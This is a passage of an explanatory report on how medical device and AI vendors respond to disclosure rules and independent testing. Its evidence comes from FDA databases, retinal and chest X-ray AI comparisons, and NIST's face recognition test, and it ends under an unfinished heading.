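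The companies known to have used the exemption differ widely in size and product range. Medtronic, one of the largest and most varied device makers, used it for its Covidien staplers. Ethicon, the other big stapler maker and part of Johnson & Johnson, said it had not used it. But KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* showed that LifeScan, which Johnson & Johnson owned until 2018, made almost all the blood glucose meters behind 2.4 million of the hidden reports. Sientra, a much smaller company that mainly sold breast implants, also appears in the data.

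The FDA gave a related exemption to the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot, a large company that depends heavily on that one product line. The company filed a single public report covering about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits and sent the details directly to the FDA.

In these examples, neither size nor a wide product range kept companies from using the exemptions. Finding out which kind of company used them more often would require a count of the firms that could have applied but didn't.

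### After the release

Cunningham and Kao (2025), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, used the release to study how companies respond when bad news about their products comes out. They followed 5,180 product markets, such as surgical staplers and dental implants, from 2003 to 2023. They counted a market as exposed if the hidden database held at least one report about it, and measured innovation by applications to sell new devices.

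Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in exposed markets after 2019 with the change in other markets over the same years. Anything that affected all markets equally therefore drops out. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(applications) = β × (exposed market after the release) + market effect + year effect + error

The estimate of β was −0.207. Since e^−0.207 is about 0.81, applications in exposed markets fell by about 19% relative to the others. The figure is approximate because zero has no logarithm and in most years most markets had no applications. The Covid-19 pandemic, which began a few months after the release, doesn't seem to explain the fall, which was still about 16% when Cunningham and Kao left out markets and companies with Covid-related products.

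Companies might have applied less often because their own injury reports were no longer hidden, or because they had learned how badly their rivals' devices performed. The timing helps to separate these explanations, because the FDA started withdrawing exemptions in 2017, two years before it published the old reports. Applications fell by only about 3% after 2017, which could be chance, and by a further 17% after the release. Companies with hidden reports became less likely to apply after 2017, but that result is only borderline significant. Most of the fall in applications seems to have come from companies learning about their competitors.

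Among companies with earlier approvals in the exempted markets, those with reports in the hidden database cut their applications by about 21% in exposed markets and about 65% in markets for technologically related devices, compared with those that had none. The change in all other markets was not statistically significant. Cunningham and Kao describe this as a shift of research towards less exposed markets, but the companies did not file more applications there. Those markets became a larger share of their applications because they filed fewer elsewhere.

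The number of companies developing new devices in exposed markets fell by about 34%, mostly because established companies stopped doing so, though they may have gone on selling their existing devices. Fewer new companies entered too, but their products seem to have been better. Among companies with no earlier approvals in the exempted markets, the share of patents related to safety rose by about five percentage points, from an average of around 3%. Their new devices also built on more recent technology. These are indirect signs of quality, and the study doesn't measure whether the new devices injured fewer patients.

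### Having somewhere else to go

Cunningham and Kao do not test whether the response depended on a company's size or product range. The companies with earlier approvals in exempted markets filed an average of 3.65 applications, against 0.32 for the rest, so they were probably larger and more diversified. But they also had more experience and more to hide, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

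Even so, only a company with several product lines can move its research away from an exposed one. Medtronic can move its engineers to insulin pumps if staplers start to look risky. A company that makes only staplers has to improve them, carry on as before or close, unless it can pay to develop a different device and get it approved.

Lawsuits have a similar effect. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that leading device firms introduced fewer new products in categories where injured patients had sued, but not in their other categories. The amount of public information about injuries also substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. A single-product firm therefore has more reason to keep injury reports hidden.

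### An outside appraisal that companies can refuse

The FDA also has a Voluntary Improvement Program, which grew out of a 2018 pilot and rewards manufacturers for letting outsiders examine their factories. The agency's *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023) sets out the terms. Once a year, independent appraisers visit a site, interview staff and compare its working methods with a model of good practice, but they don't check whether the site is obeying the law. The company receives the detailed findings, while the FDA sees the company's name and location and a score for each area of practice. A company can withdraw at any time.

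A newly enrolled site gets a two-year break from routine FDA inspections. It can also file less paperwork when it changes how it makes a high-risk device, and the FDA aims to review such changes in 10 days instead of 30. But in the FDA's public webinar *The Voluntary Improvement Program* (2024), staff said they were missing their review targets more often than they would like.

About 120 sites had enrolled when the FDA assessed the programme for the webinar. Recalls seemed to fall faster at these sites than elsewhere, but this is weak evidence that the appraisals worked. Sites generally need a good compliance record to join, and those that volunteer may already be keener to improve.

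*Smaller Companies Next Frontier for FDA's Voluntary Improvement Program* (Orr, 2025) reports that smaller manufacturers may be reluctant to take part, although those that do join find benefits. The programme's terms suggest likely reasons. Sites pay for their own appraisals, and according to the webinar, the usual first step is persuading senior managers to spend the money. The faster reviews are worth most to a company that often changes how it makes high-risk devices. A small firm with one medium-risk product would pay for the appraisal but have little use for the faster reviews.

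Concentration may matter as well as size. Some companies have enrolled as many as 25 sites, and a company that large can try the programme at one factory first, while a company with a single factory has to open its whole business to the appraisers. The programme also issues no rating or certificate, so an unknown company misses much of the benefit it would get from certification.

Larger companies have had reservations too. McCarty (2022), in *Stakeholders see disclosure risk in FDA’s voluntary improvement program*, reported that before the FDA settled the terms, a coalition of device makers wanted protection from having to hand over programme information in product liability lawsuits. A company that looks for its own weaknesses creates a written record of them, which an injured patient's lawyer could use against it.

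### Start-ups with little evidence

Guo, Ashrafian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges for the evaluation of digital health solutions* that many digital health products, such as wellness apps, fall outside regulators' remit. The makers of these products, unlike drug companies, can often sell them without a clinical trial.

In *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups*, Day, Shah and colleagues (2022) scored 224 American companies on their clinical evidence, giving one point for every registered clinical trial and one for every FDA filing. The companies all sold digital products for preventing, diagnosing or treating disease and had raised at least $2 million in a round of venture funding. The median score was 1, with 98 companies (44%) scoring zero and 45 (20%) scoring five or more. Of the 98 that scored zero, 32 still made numerical claims on their websites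 about improving patients' health.

A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Day and colleagues report no correlation between a company's score and its total funding, though their r² of 0.08 indicates a weak relationship, with funding accounting for 8% of the variation in scores. The company's age accounted for 18%. Companies that sold to employers scored higher on average (3.1) than those that sold to health insurers (2.0), perhaps because employers demanded more evidence or had more products to choose from.

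The score is a crude measure. A trial that showed a product didn't work counted as much as one that showed it did, and some of the FDA filings were compulsory. A company that scored zero may never have been offered a test, so a zero doesn't show that it refused one. Companies' responses to invitations to test diagnostic AI show refusals more directly.

The study also has no diversified firms to compare with the start-ups, because its funding database left out large technology conglomerates. The 44% may therefore reflect reliance on one product, or large companies' health apps may have just as little supporting evidence.

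### How much testing companies would choose

*Regulating New Product Testing* (Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck, 2024) models how much testing companies choose to do when no rule requires it. Its figures are based on coronary stents, the small tubes that hold blocked arteries open. Between 2004 and 2013, Europe required much less testing of stents than the United States did, so European data showed which products would reach the market under light rules.

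Nobody in the model hides anything. The company and the doctors who buy its stent are equally unsure how good it is, and everyone sees the test results. A stent's average value to patients is

δ = Q − (ρ/2)σ²

where Q is its expected quality, σ² is the remaining uncertainty about that quality and ρ is how much buyers dislike uncertainty. Each test costs the same and reduces σ², but by less each time. If the first test halves the uncertainty, for example, the second removes only a further sixth of the original amount.

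Makers of better stents have more reason to test. In the model, a stent with no competitors has a market share of e^δ/(1 + e^δ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing removes enough uncertainty to raise δ by 1. A weak stent's share rises from 5% to 12% when its δ goes from −3 to −2, while a stronger stent's share rises from 38% to 62% when its δ goes from −0.5 to 0.5. The better stent can also sell at a higher price, which further increases its maker's gain from testing.

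Even so, companies test too little. A company pays the full cost of each test, but hospitals bargain over the device's price and keep about half of the benefit. Competition can push a company to test more to win customers from a rival, but in most of the simulations it reduced testing because each company had fewer sales from which to recover the cost.

Collard-Wexler and colleagues compared several rules with an ideal regulator that sets the right amount of testing for every product. Each percentage is the total benefit to patients and companies under a rule, after costs, as a share of the benefit under the ideal regulator.

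| Rule | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|
| No testing requirement | 63% |
| At least 12 rounds of testing | 93% |
| At least 15 rounds of testing | 72% |
| A minimum quality standard after testing | 78% |

With no testing requirement, a company with a mid-quality stent hardly tests it, while one with a stent better than 90% of the others runs about eight rounds of tests. A 12-round minimum makes both test more. It also keeps out the weakest stents, whose makers couldn't earn back the cost of testing, which leaves more room for better ones to enter later. A 15-round minimum also drives away too many good products. A quality standard does worse than the 12-round minimum because it requires the most testing for weak stents, whereas the ideal regulator would test the best ones most.

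The model shows that a single-product firm with a good product can have reason to test it without being required to. It can't show whether fear of ruin or reputational spillover would change how much a company tests, because every company in it sells a single stent and cares only about its average profit. The best minimum testing requirement varies between markets. It is lower where the market is small, and for highly experimental devices it can be close to zero, because few doctors would buy them at first and their makers couldn't afford much testing.

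## Eye and chest scans: which AI vendors accepted an independent test

Researchers who compare commercial products usually name only the companies that took part. Two studies of software for diabetic eye disease are more useful because they also list every invited organisation that did not take part.

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. Health services therefore photograph patients' eyes regularly, and trained graders check the photographs for damage. Dozens of companies sell AI software that could do some of this work. Most of the software in the two studies was already in clinical use or had a regulator's approval, so a company could refuse the comparison and keep selling its product.

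### Two invitation lists

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, invited 23 organisations to have their software tested on 311,604 eye photographs of veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Each participant sent a computer with its software installed and locked, and the researchers ran it without an internet connection and erased it afterwards. Five companies completed the study and submitted seven programs in total. The 18 invitees that did not complete it included Google, Microsoft and the IT services company Cognizant.

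The researchers had agreed in advance to label the programs A to G and keep the makers' names out of the results, "to encourage participation". The programs flagged between 51% and 86% of diseased cases (their sensitivity) and correctly cleared between 60% and 84% of healthy ones (their specificity). In a sample that specialists regraded, program A missed about a quarter of the most advanced cases. A hospital could not tell from the paper whether it was using program A.

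Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) invited 25 manufacturers twice and gave them 15 months to submit their software. Eight took part. The researchers ran the eight programs on about 1.2 million photographs from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, and published every result under the maker's name in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*.

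Some of the named results were unfavourable to the companies. The English screening programme expects its human graders to catch more than 85% of cases that need referral and to correctly clear 80% of those that don't (the specificity standard). Only Remidio's software met both standards. MONA.health's caught 84.2% of the cases that needed referral and Retmarker's caught 83.7%. NEC's caught the most, 98.7%, but it also flagged about 70% of the visits in which the patient did not need referral.

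The programs look better for the job Rudnicka and colleagues have in mind, which is to clear low-risk patients and pass the rest to human graders. A false alarm then takes up a grader's time rather than causing an unnecessary hospital visit. All eight programs detected moderate to severe disease at least as well as the first human grader.

### Sorting the invitees by product range

In the tables below, a company counts as diversified if it or its parent group also does substantial business outside health care. All other companies count as narrow, including a few with several medical products. The Singapore Eye Research Institute and Scottish Health Innovations, which develops inventions from Scotland's health service, have their own column because they are not ordinary companies.

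| Invitees that took part | Diversified | Narrow | Public or research body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, results unnamed | 0 of 3 | 5 of 19 (26%) | 0 of 1 |
| 2025, results named | 1 of 2 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 0 of 1 |

| Group | Took part | Did not take part |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, diversified | None | Cognizant, Google, Microsoft |
| 2021, narrow | AirDoc, Eyenuk, OphtAI, Retina-AI Health, Retmarker | AEye, D-EYE, Diagnos, DreamUp Vision, IDx, Intelligent Retinal Imaging Systems, Medios, Remidio, RetinAI, RetinaLyze, SigTuple, Spect, VisionQuest, Xtend.AI |
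| 2025, diversified | NEC | Google/Verily |
| 2025, narrow | Artelus, Evolucare, EyeCheckup, Eyenuk, MONA.health, Remidio, Retmarker | Airdoc, Digital Diagnostics, Eye2you, Eyetelligence, EyRis, iHealthScreen, Intelligent Retinal Imaging Systems, Optomed, RetinAI, Retina-AI Health, RetinaLyze, SigTuple, TeleMedC, Thirona, VUNO |

Narrow companies accepted 12 of their 41 invitations (29%), and diversified companies accepted one of five (20%). If dependence on one product made companies avoid tests, narrow companies should have accepted a smaller share than diversified ones.

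But the numbers are far too small to establish a difference in either direction. Suppose product range had no effect in 2021, and the five participants were a random draw from the 23 invitees. The chance that Google, Microsoft and Cognizant would all end up among the 18 non-participants is

18/23 × 17/22 × 16/21 ≈ 0.46

or 46%. At least ten of the 23 invitees would have had to be diversified before the absence of them all became less than 5% likely. Over the two studies together, a random draw would produce one acceptance or none from the diversified companies about 61% of the time. Google also appears on both lists, so the five invitations went to only four companies.

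The result for 2025 also depends on which companies count as diversified. Evolucare, which sells the OphtAI program, also makes record-keeping software for hospitals. If it counted as diversified, two of three diversified companies would have taken part instead of one of two.

The lists also can't show whether product range matters separately from size, because all four diversified companies belong to very large groups and most of the narrow ones are small. Neither list includes a small company with unrelated businesses or a company the size of OpenAI that depends on one product.

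### Why an invitee might not take part

Neither study gives a reason for each absence, and a company that did not take part did not necessarily refuse. It may never have answered, may have agreed but failed to deliver working software, or may have had nothing suitable to send. Rudnicka and colleagues describe their 25 invitees as only potentially eligible, because some may have lacked the European safety certificate the study required. Lee and colleagues tested only programs that had a regulator's approval or were in use in clinics, and some of the technology giants may not have had such a program.

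The terms of a test can also put a good product at a disadvantage. The veterans' health system refers patients with any sign of retinopathy, and the 2021 study used that threshold. Many other health systems refer only patients with at least moderate disease. IDx's program looks for disease that is more than mild, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, and it caught 87.2% of such cases in the trial that preceded its approval. In the 2021 study, it could have scored lower for ignoring mild cases, as it was designed to do. Lee and colleagues stated the threshold in their invitation letter, so IDx could have anticipated this.

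IDx also had less to prove than most companies, because in 2018 its program became the first of its kind that American regulators cleared to detect the disease without a doctor's input. The company, which now trades as Digital Diagnostics, was invited to both studies and took part in neither. Google already had a good result too, since its researchers had reported a sensitivity above 96% in their own 2016 study. A company in that position has less to gain from another test and could harm its reputation if it does badly.

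Rudnicka and colleagues also suggest that some vendors may have stayed out because they feared a poor result. They note that the eight that took part may have trained their software on people similar to those in London. If either is true, the published scores are better than the market as a whole would have achieved.

Some companies that stay out of one comparison take part in others. Optomed, which makes handheld eye cameras, did not join the 2025 study, but it was one of the institutions behind *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues, 2024), which tested the programs on photographs from Optomed's own camera. Optomed had more control over that test than an outside examiner would have given it, so its participation is weak evidence that the company welcomes outside scrutiny.

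### The companies on both lists

Twelve organisations received invitations to both studies. Their choices are more informative than the totals because they show how the same organisation responded to different terms.

| Took part in | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Both studies | Eyenuk, OphtAI (Evolucare), Retmarker |
| Only the 2021 study, with results unnamed | Airdoc, Retina-AI Health |
| Only the 2025 study, with results named | Remidio |
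| Neither | Google, IDx (Digital Diagnostics), Intelligent Retinal Imaging Systems, RetinAI, RetinaLyze, SigTuple |

Eleven of the twelve vendors are narrow. Three of those took part twice, three once and five not at all, so the number of unrelated businesses they owned does not explain the difference.

Airdoc and Retina-AI Health did what one would expect of companies that accept a test only if their results are anonymous. But other explanations fit equally well. Airdoc is based in China and Retina-AI Health in Texas, and either may have had little interest in selling to the English health service. Remidio made the opposite choice, and participation was higher in the study that named vendors (32%) than in the one that didn't (22%). Naming evidently did not drive most vendors away, but the two studies also differed in what participants could gain.

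### The pull of a national contract

The London study was meant to help officials decide which programs the English screening service could use. The service held more than 2.2 million appointments in the year to March 2018, and its graders look at over 12 million photographs a year. Rudnicka and colleagues had earlier estimated that letting software clear the low-risk cases could save £8 million to £10 million a year. In *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) call a contract with a national screening programme "a major financial win for any company".

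Such a contract would matter most to a company with little other income. Kicky van Leeuwen, who advises hospitals on buying medical AI, says many vendors are in a precarious position in EMJ's *Kicky van Leeuwen Interview* (2025). One had recently closed, and another had sold for €1 million, far less than its investors had put in. For such a company, a share of the English screening work could decide whether it survives, while the same contract would add very little to Google's revenue.

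Depending on one product can therefore make a company more willing to be tested when certification could win it a large contract. The London study can't show how much this mattered, because the organisers offered every company the same prospect and 15 companies with narrow product ranges still did not take part.

NEC, the only diversified participant, had an unusual reason to join. Its software already stores and manages the screening records in north-east London. Automated grading would extend that business, and a rival that won the grading work might threaten the rest. A diversified company may treat a test differently when the product on trial supports one of its existing contracts.

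AI vendors can win hospital contracts without a good result in an independent comparison. In 2023 the British government gave 12 groups of English hospitals £21 million to buy AI for reading scans. Annalise.ai, whose software reads chest X-rays, won tenders in six of them, as Clinical Services Journal's *Significant breakthrough in UK's fight against lung cancer* reports. Those six groups take 2.5 million chest X-rays a year, about 35% of England's total. Yet NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments and tools to use, lists Annalise's product among 13 that need more research. Vendors have less reason to enter an independent comparison if hospitals will buy their products without one.

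### Chest X-rays

Van Leeuwen also led Project AIR, a Dutch initiative to test radiology AI products on the same images. In *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance* (2024), Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues identified 17 eligible products and tested nine. Seven were built to find small growths in the lungs, called nodules, and two to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* names the eight vendors of the nine products. Seven had narrow product ranges: Annalise.ai, Infervision, Lunit, Milvue, Oxipit, Visiana and VUNO. The eighth, Siemens Healthineers, makes scanners and laboratory equipment, and its majority owner, Siemens, builds trains and factory machinery.

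The researchers scored the nodule programs by area under the curve, the chance that a program gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a nodule than to a random one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1. Human readers averaged 0.81. Lunit's program scored 0.93, Annalise's 0.90, Oxipit's 0.88 and Milvue's 0.86. The programs from Siemens Healthineers, Infervision and VUNO did not differ detectably from the human readers.

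Siemens Healthineers is well known, so a poor result for a minor product could damage its wider reputation. It took part in the test anyway. Its software did not clearly outperform the radiologists, while software from four much smaller companies did. This one case shows that the risk to reputation doesn't always keep a well-known company out of independent tests, though it can't show that the risk is unimportant.

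VUNO entered two products in Project AIR and none in the London eye study. Its product range was much the same each time, so something else must explain the different choices, perhaps the quality of each product or its target market.

Lunit used its top ranking in its marketing. It sponsored RAD Magazine's notice *Lunit Insight CXR ranked top for lung nodule detection in independent study*, which promotes the company's stand at a British trade conference. The study has no results for eight eligible products. Diagnostic Imaging's *Four out of seven AI algorithms offer better lung nodule detection* reports that several vendors declined but does not name them, so Siemens Healthineers' acceptance can't be compared with refusals by other diversified companies.

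Besouw (2024), in *Lung nodule detection on X-ray*, invited earlier participants to enter updated versions in a second round, so a vendor with a poor score could try again. Companies that had missed the first round could also enter. The organisers kept the test images confidential so that vendors could not train their software on them. A second round makes a poor score less damaging, because once an updated version scores better, the poor score applies only to an old version. This should matter most to a company with only one product.

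In *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection*, published in May 2026, Maiter, Taylor and colleagues describe a larger test of chest X-ray software. They ran seven products on X-rays of 5,235 patients whom family doctors had referred to hospitals in Sheffield. Of these patients, 72 had confirmed lung cancer with a tumour visible on the X-ray. The weakest program found 15 of the 72 tumours (20.8%) and the strongest found 56 (77.8%). Radiologists had found 43 in their original reports.

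All seven programs raised more false alarms than the radiologists had, with the excess ranging from 10 to 2,039. If each extra false alarm had led to a more detailed CT scan, the added cost would have been between about £1,200 and £244,000, depending on the program.

However, a hospital can't use these figures to choose a product. The seven makers are publicly known: Annalise.ai, Gleamer, Infervision, Milvue, Oxipit, Qure.ai and Rayscape. But RT Medical, a Brazilian imaging company, reports that the study did not link them to their scores. This anonymity protects a weak product and hurts a strong one, because buyers have as much reason to doubt the program that found 56 tumours as the one that found 15.

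All seven makers specialise in medical AI, and all are on NICE's list of 13 chest X-ray products. Of the other six companies on the list, Lunit, Riverain and VUNO are also narrow, while Samsung, Siemens Healthineers and SenseTime are diversified. If Maiter and colleagues had invited all 13 and seven had accepted at random, all three diversified companies would have been missing only 7% of the time. That would be stronger evidence than the eye studies provide, though still not conclusive. But NICE drew up its list for a different purpose, and the list doesn't show which companies were invited. Lunit's absence is another reason not to read too much into the pattern, since Lunit had come first in Project AIR and had no obvious reason to avoid a test.

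### Publishing the names of those who decline

Cleland and colleagues want every such comparison to publish a list of the companies it invited and how each responded, and to admit only companies that agree in advance to have their results published by name. They say the vendors asked for anonymity in the 2021 eye study. They compare the outcome to a cancer trial in which one drug prolongs patients' lives but nobody is allowed to know which one.

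They accept that insisting on names may put off vendors with weak products, making the volunteers look better than the market as a whole. Publishing the invitation list lets readers see how large this bias might be, though it doesn't remove it. Readers can be more confident that a study reflects the market if eight of nine invited vendors took part than if eight of 25 did.

The unravelling argument assumes that buyers know when a seller has chosen to say nothing. A hospital that doesn't find its supplier in a comparison of eight programs can't tell whether the supplier refused, failed to qualify or never heard about the study. Publishing a list of vendors' responses also helps customers, because it narrows down the possible reasons and lets the hospital ask its supplier to explain.

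A refusal gives the hospital stronger evidence of a poor program when refusals are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one program in five is poor, and that 40% of companies with good programs accept an invitation but only 10% of those with poor ones do. Of every 100 companies, 34 take part and 66 refuse, and 18 of those 66 have poor programs. A refusal therefore raises the chance that a program is poor from 20% to only 27%. If 90% of the companies with good programs accepted, only 26 companies would refuse, including the same 18 with poor programs, and the chance would be 69%.

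Acceptance rates in the eye studies were 22% and 32%, so publishing the refusals would probably have embarrassed few companies at first. Refusing would become more embarrassing as taking part became normal. Large customers could speed this up by requiring a named test before they buy, and Cleland and colleagues urge health services to recommend such tests when they buy. Van Leeuwen makes a similar case in *Validatie en implementatie van commerciële AI-software in de radiologie*, a 2023 article for the Dutch radiologists' society (NVvR). If hospitals and insurers used Project AIR's results to decide what to buy or reimburse, vendors would have a strong incentive to enter and to keep improving their products.

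The same article compares Project AIR with consumer organisations that test household goods. Those organisations can buy a washing machine in a shop and test it without the maker's approval. Testers of medical AI usually need the vendor to supply and install the software, so the vendor can block the test.

A bare list of refusals could also be unfair, because it would group a company whose product did not qualify, or was built for a different threshold, with one that was hiding a bad product. The 2021 and 2025 eye studies both have this weakness, because they name the organisations that stayed out without giving each one's answer. Studies could fix much of this by recording whether each company was ineligible, did not reply, declined or withdrew, especially if they let the company add a sentence explaining why. Withdrawals matter most, because a company that pulls out after its software has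 run may already know its score.

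## Face recognition: specialist vendors entered the US government's test and several technology giants did not

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, runs a permanent public test of face recognition software. Any developer in the world can enter free of charge, and NIST publishes the results under each developer's name. Because entry is open, there is no list of invitations and replies like those in the eye-screening studies.

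The test has two main forms. In the one-to-one test, software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. In the one-to-many test, software searches a database for the person in a photograph, as police do with a picture of a suspect.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes that year's one-to-many test. Each developer adapted its software to an interface NIST specified and submitted it in compiled form, which hides how the software works. NIST ran the programs on its own computers, using photographs withheld from the developers. The main set held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. Developers paid only for the engineering work needed to fit the interface.

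The results varied widely. In a search of 1.6 million people, Microsoft's best program failed to rank the right person first in 0.23% of cases, while programs from Micro Focus, a British software company, failed in about half. Grother and colleagues wrote that some developers' algorithms "should not be deployed". A company with a poor product therefore risked having the US government say so publicly.

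### Who entered and who stayed out

The 2018 report gives the number of developers as 45 in one place and 40 in another, and its tables list 40. Most were specialists in face recognition or security technology, such as Ever AI and Rank One Computing in the United States, Cognitec in Germany and Yitu in China. At least five companies had their main business in other fields: Microsoft, Micro Focus, the Japanese electronics group NEC, the cash-handling machine maker Glory and the media software company RealNetworks.

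Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM did not enter the test, as Kaye reported in *This little-known facial-recognition accuracy test has big influence*. Their reasons probably differed. Apple used face recognition mainly to unlock its own devices, and Google did not sell a general face recognition service, so neither had many customers to win with a good ranking. Amazon and IBM both sold the technology to American police forces, according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*, so they did have customers to win. IBM was reportedly working with NIST on accuracy across demographic groups while it decided whether to enter.

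Other very large technology companies did take part. The Washington Post reported that the entrants by December 2019 included Intel and Panasonic, and NIST (2021) lists Canon and Acer among the newcomers of late 2020.

Some specialists may also have stayed out. Grother and colleagues say that a number of other companies claiming to offer face recognition did not enter, but don't name them. Without those names, nobody can work out whether specialists were more likely to enter than diversified firms.

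### Contracts and second chances

A good ranking could bring in business. The State Department chose software from Idemia, a French identity technology company, to screen passport applications, citing how accurate it was in NIST's tests compared with software from other suppliers outside Russia and China. Ever AI's chief executive said there had been "a pretty steady stream of customers" since its results came out. An NEC executive said that federal agencies don't buy without checking with NIST. These examples all come from Biometric Update's summary of a *Wired* article.

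The evidence is one-sided because successful companies are the ones that talk about their rankings. Companies could also sell to police without a ranking, as Amazon and IBM did. But a ranking probably helped Ever AI, which few buyers knew, more than it would have helped either of them.

The test also limited the damage from a poor result. Companies could submit prototypes, up to seven each in 2018. They received technical feedback after the first round in February and could try again in June. Neurotechnology, a Lithuanian specialist, cut its misses about fivefold between the two rounds. In the one-to-one test, developers can send a new version every four months, so they can soon replace a bad score, as with Project AIR's second round.

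Entrants could also choose which results to advertise. NIST reports accuracy for several kinds of photograph and several uses, and the best program for one use isn't always the best for another. One use is a police search in which a human checks the program's first suggestion. With 12 million people in the database, Microsoft's program missed the right person in 0.45% of these searches. At a stricter setting, where only one in a thousand searches for someone not in the database produced a false match, Microsoft's program missed 15.8%, while one from the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology, a Chinese research institute, missed 10.7%. Each developer could advertise the comparison in which it beat the other. However, NIST publishes the full results, so a buyer can check what an advertisement leaves out.

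Companies that entered also risked NIST using their software to answer new questions. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) compared the accuracy of 189 algorithms from 99 developers across sex, age, and race or country of birth. Many of the algorithms mistook two different people for the same person 10 to more than 100 times as often in some groups as in others. A famous company had reason to fear a headline about racial bias even if its overall accuracy was excellent.

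### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American single-product firm that had much to fear from bad publicity. It sells police a face search engine built from billions of photographs that it collected from the internet without the subjects' consent. It had sold the product for some time before it entered a NIST test in 2021. Hill, in *Clearview AI finally takes part in a federal accuracy test*, described this as the first time a third party had tested its algorithm.

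Clearview's program came 11th on mugshots and in the top five in every other category in the one-to-one results of 28 October 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*. But Clearview's customers mostly want to identify a stranger, which the one-to-one test doesn't measure, as Techdirt's *Clearview Finally Submits AI For Independent Testing* pointed out.

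Clearview entered the one-to-many test within weeks. FindBiometrics reported that it was the most accurate American entrant and ranked in the world's top ten in every category. The company promptly advertised the two results in a press release as proof of its "superiority" (Clearview AI, 2021).

Even the one-to-many test was much easier than the searches Clearview sells. The largest database in NIST's 2018 test held 12 million people, while Clearview's held about 10 billion photographs. Grother and colleagues found that the share of misses usually grows with the number of people in the database, N, roughly as

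misses = aN^b

For Microsoft's best program, the exponent b was about 0.17. If the same pattern held for a database 833 times larger, misses would rise by a factor of 833^0.17, or about three. That is a modest increase, but a larger database also contains more lookalikes, and photographs from the internet are often of lower quality than mugshots.

Clearview's record fits both sides of the argument about single-product firms. It first sold its product without an outside test, in line with the common-sense prediction, and then entered two public tests in quick succession. It could measure its own accuracy beforehand, so it may have waited until it expected to do well. The tests also didn't cover the main complaint against it, which was how it had obtained the photographs. Entering them could therefore help sales at little risk.

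### Amazon's explanation

In January 2019, while disputing MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini's study of bias, Amazon gave its reason for staying out of NIST's test. Its face recognition service, Rekognition, runs on the computers of its cloud business, AWS. In the first version of its statement, quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*, Amazon said that NIST tested a simple model in isolation, whereas Rekognition combined several models and data systems.

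Amazon reworded this on 1 February. The revised statement, AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, says that Rekognition can't be "downloaded" for testing outside AWS, and that testing its parts separately can't reproduce the way customers use it. Amazon offered instead to work with NIST on a test of the online service.

Patrick Grother, who led NIST's testing, told The Washington Post that other companies with cloud-based systems had managed to submit their software. He said Microsoft had sent "very capable and very reliable software" and that the test remained open to Amazon. Lauren Chambers of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts argued on the group's site, Privacy SOS, that Amazon's absence showed that it put its reputation ahead of independent verification, since 99 other vendors had packaged their algorithms for NIST.

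Amazon's objection has some merit, because NIST tests prototypes, which may perform differently from the service that customers buy. But this is true of every entrant, and a prototype would still have shown how well Amazon's basic technology matched faces. Testing the online service would also have meant sending NIST's hidden photographs to a developer's computers. Chambers's claim about Amazon's motive is harder to assess, because a company could have given the same technical explanation whether it feared a bad score or saw little benefit in entering.

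Amazon published tests of its own instead. In one, it compared photographs of politicians with a million other faces and found no false matches at its recommended setting, which requires 99% confidence. A strict setting prevents false matches partly by rejecting true ones, as Microsoft's results in the NIST test show, but Amazon's statement doesn't include the number of true matches Rekognition missed at that setting.

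### Why Microsoft wanted a compulsory test

Microsoft also sold face recognition as a small part of a large cloud business, yet it entered the test and then asked for a law to make outside testing compulsory. Its president, Brad Smith, called for the law in a speech on 6 December 2018, about two weeks after NIST published the results (transcript in Brookings Institution, *Facial Recognition*, 2018). Smith said that Microsoft's algorithms had come out at or very near the top, and that the company wanted regulation "not because we're behind, but because we are ahead".

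Smith's proposal would have required any company offering face recognition over the internet to let outsiders test it for accuracy and unfair bias through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the service. This would have largely answered Amazon's objection, since testers would use the same service as customers. Smith thought it could be enough for one influential state to adopt the requirement, because any company that wanted to do business there would have to open its service to testers, and buyers everywhere could then see the results.

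Smith mainly argued that without a legal minimum, companies would have to choose between acting responsibly and winning customers. He said Microsoft had turned down deals because it feared buyers would use the technology to violate people's rights, and he didn't want less careful rivals to take over the market. He also compared independent testing of face recognition to the work of *Consumer Reports*, which he credited with making cars safer.

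The proposal also suited Microsoft commercially. It had already been tested and knew that it had done well, while a law would have forced Amazon to reveal how its service compared. Amazon was selling to police without a NIST score, so buyers' suspicion alone had evidently not been enough to cause unravelling.

A good result may also have helped Microsoft's other businesses. Smith said Microsoft employees had raised concerns about face recognition, and a good score made it easier to present the whole company as responsible. Reputational spillover can therefore encourage a company to be tested when it is confident of a good result.

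### A minor product for a giant

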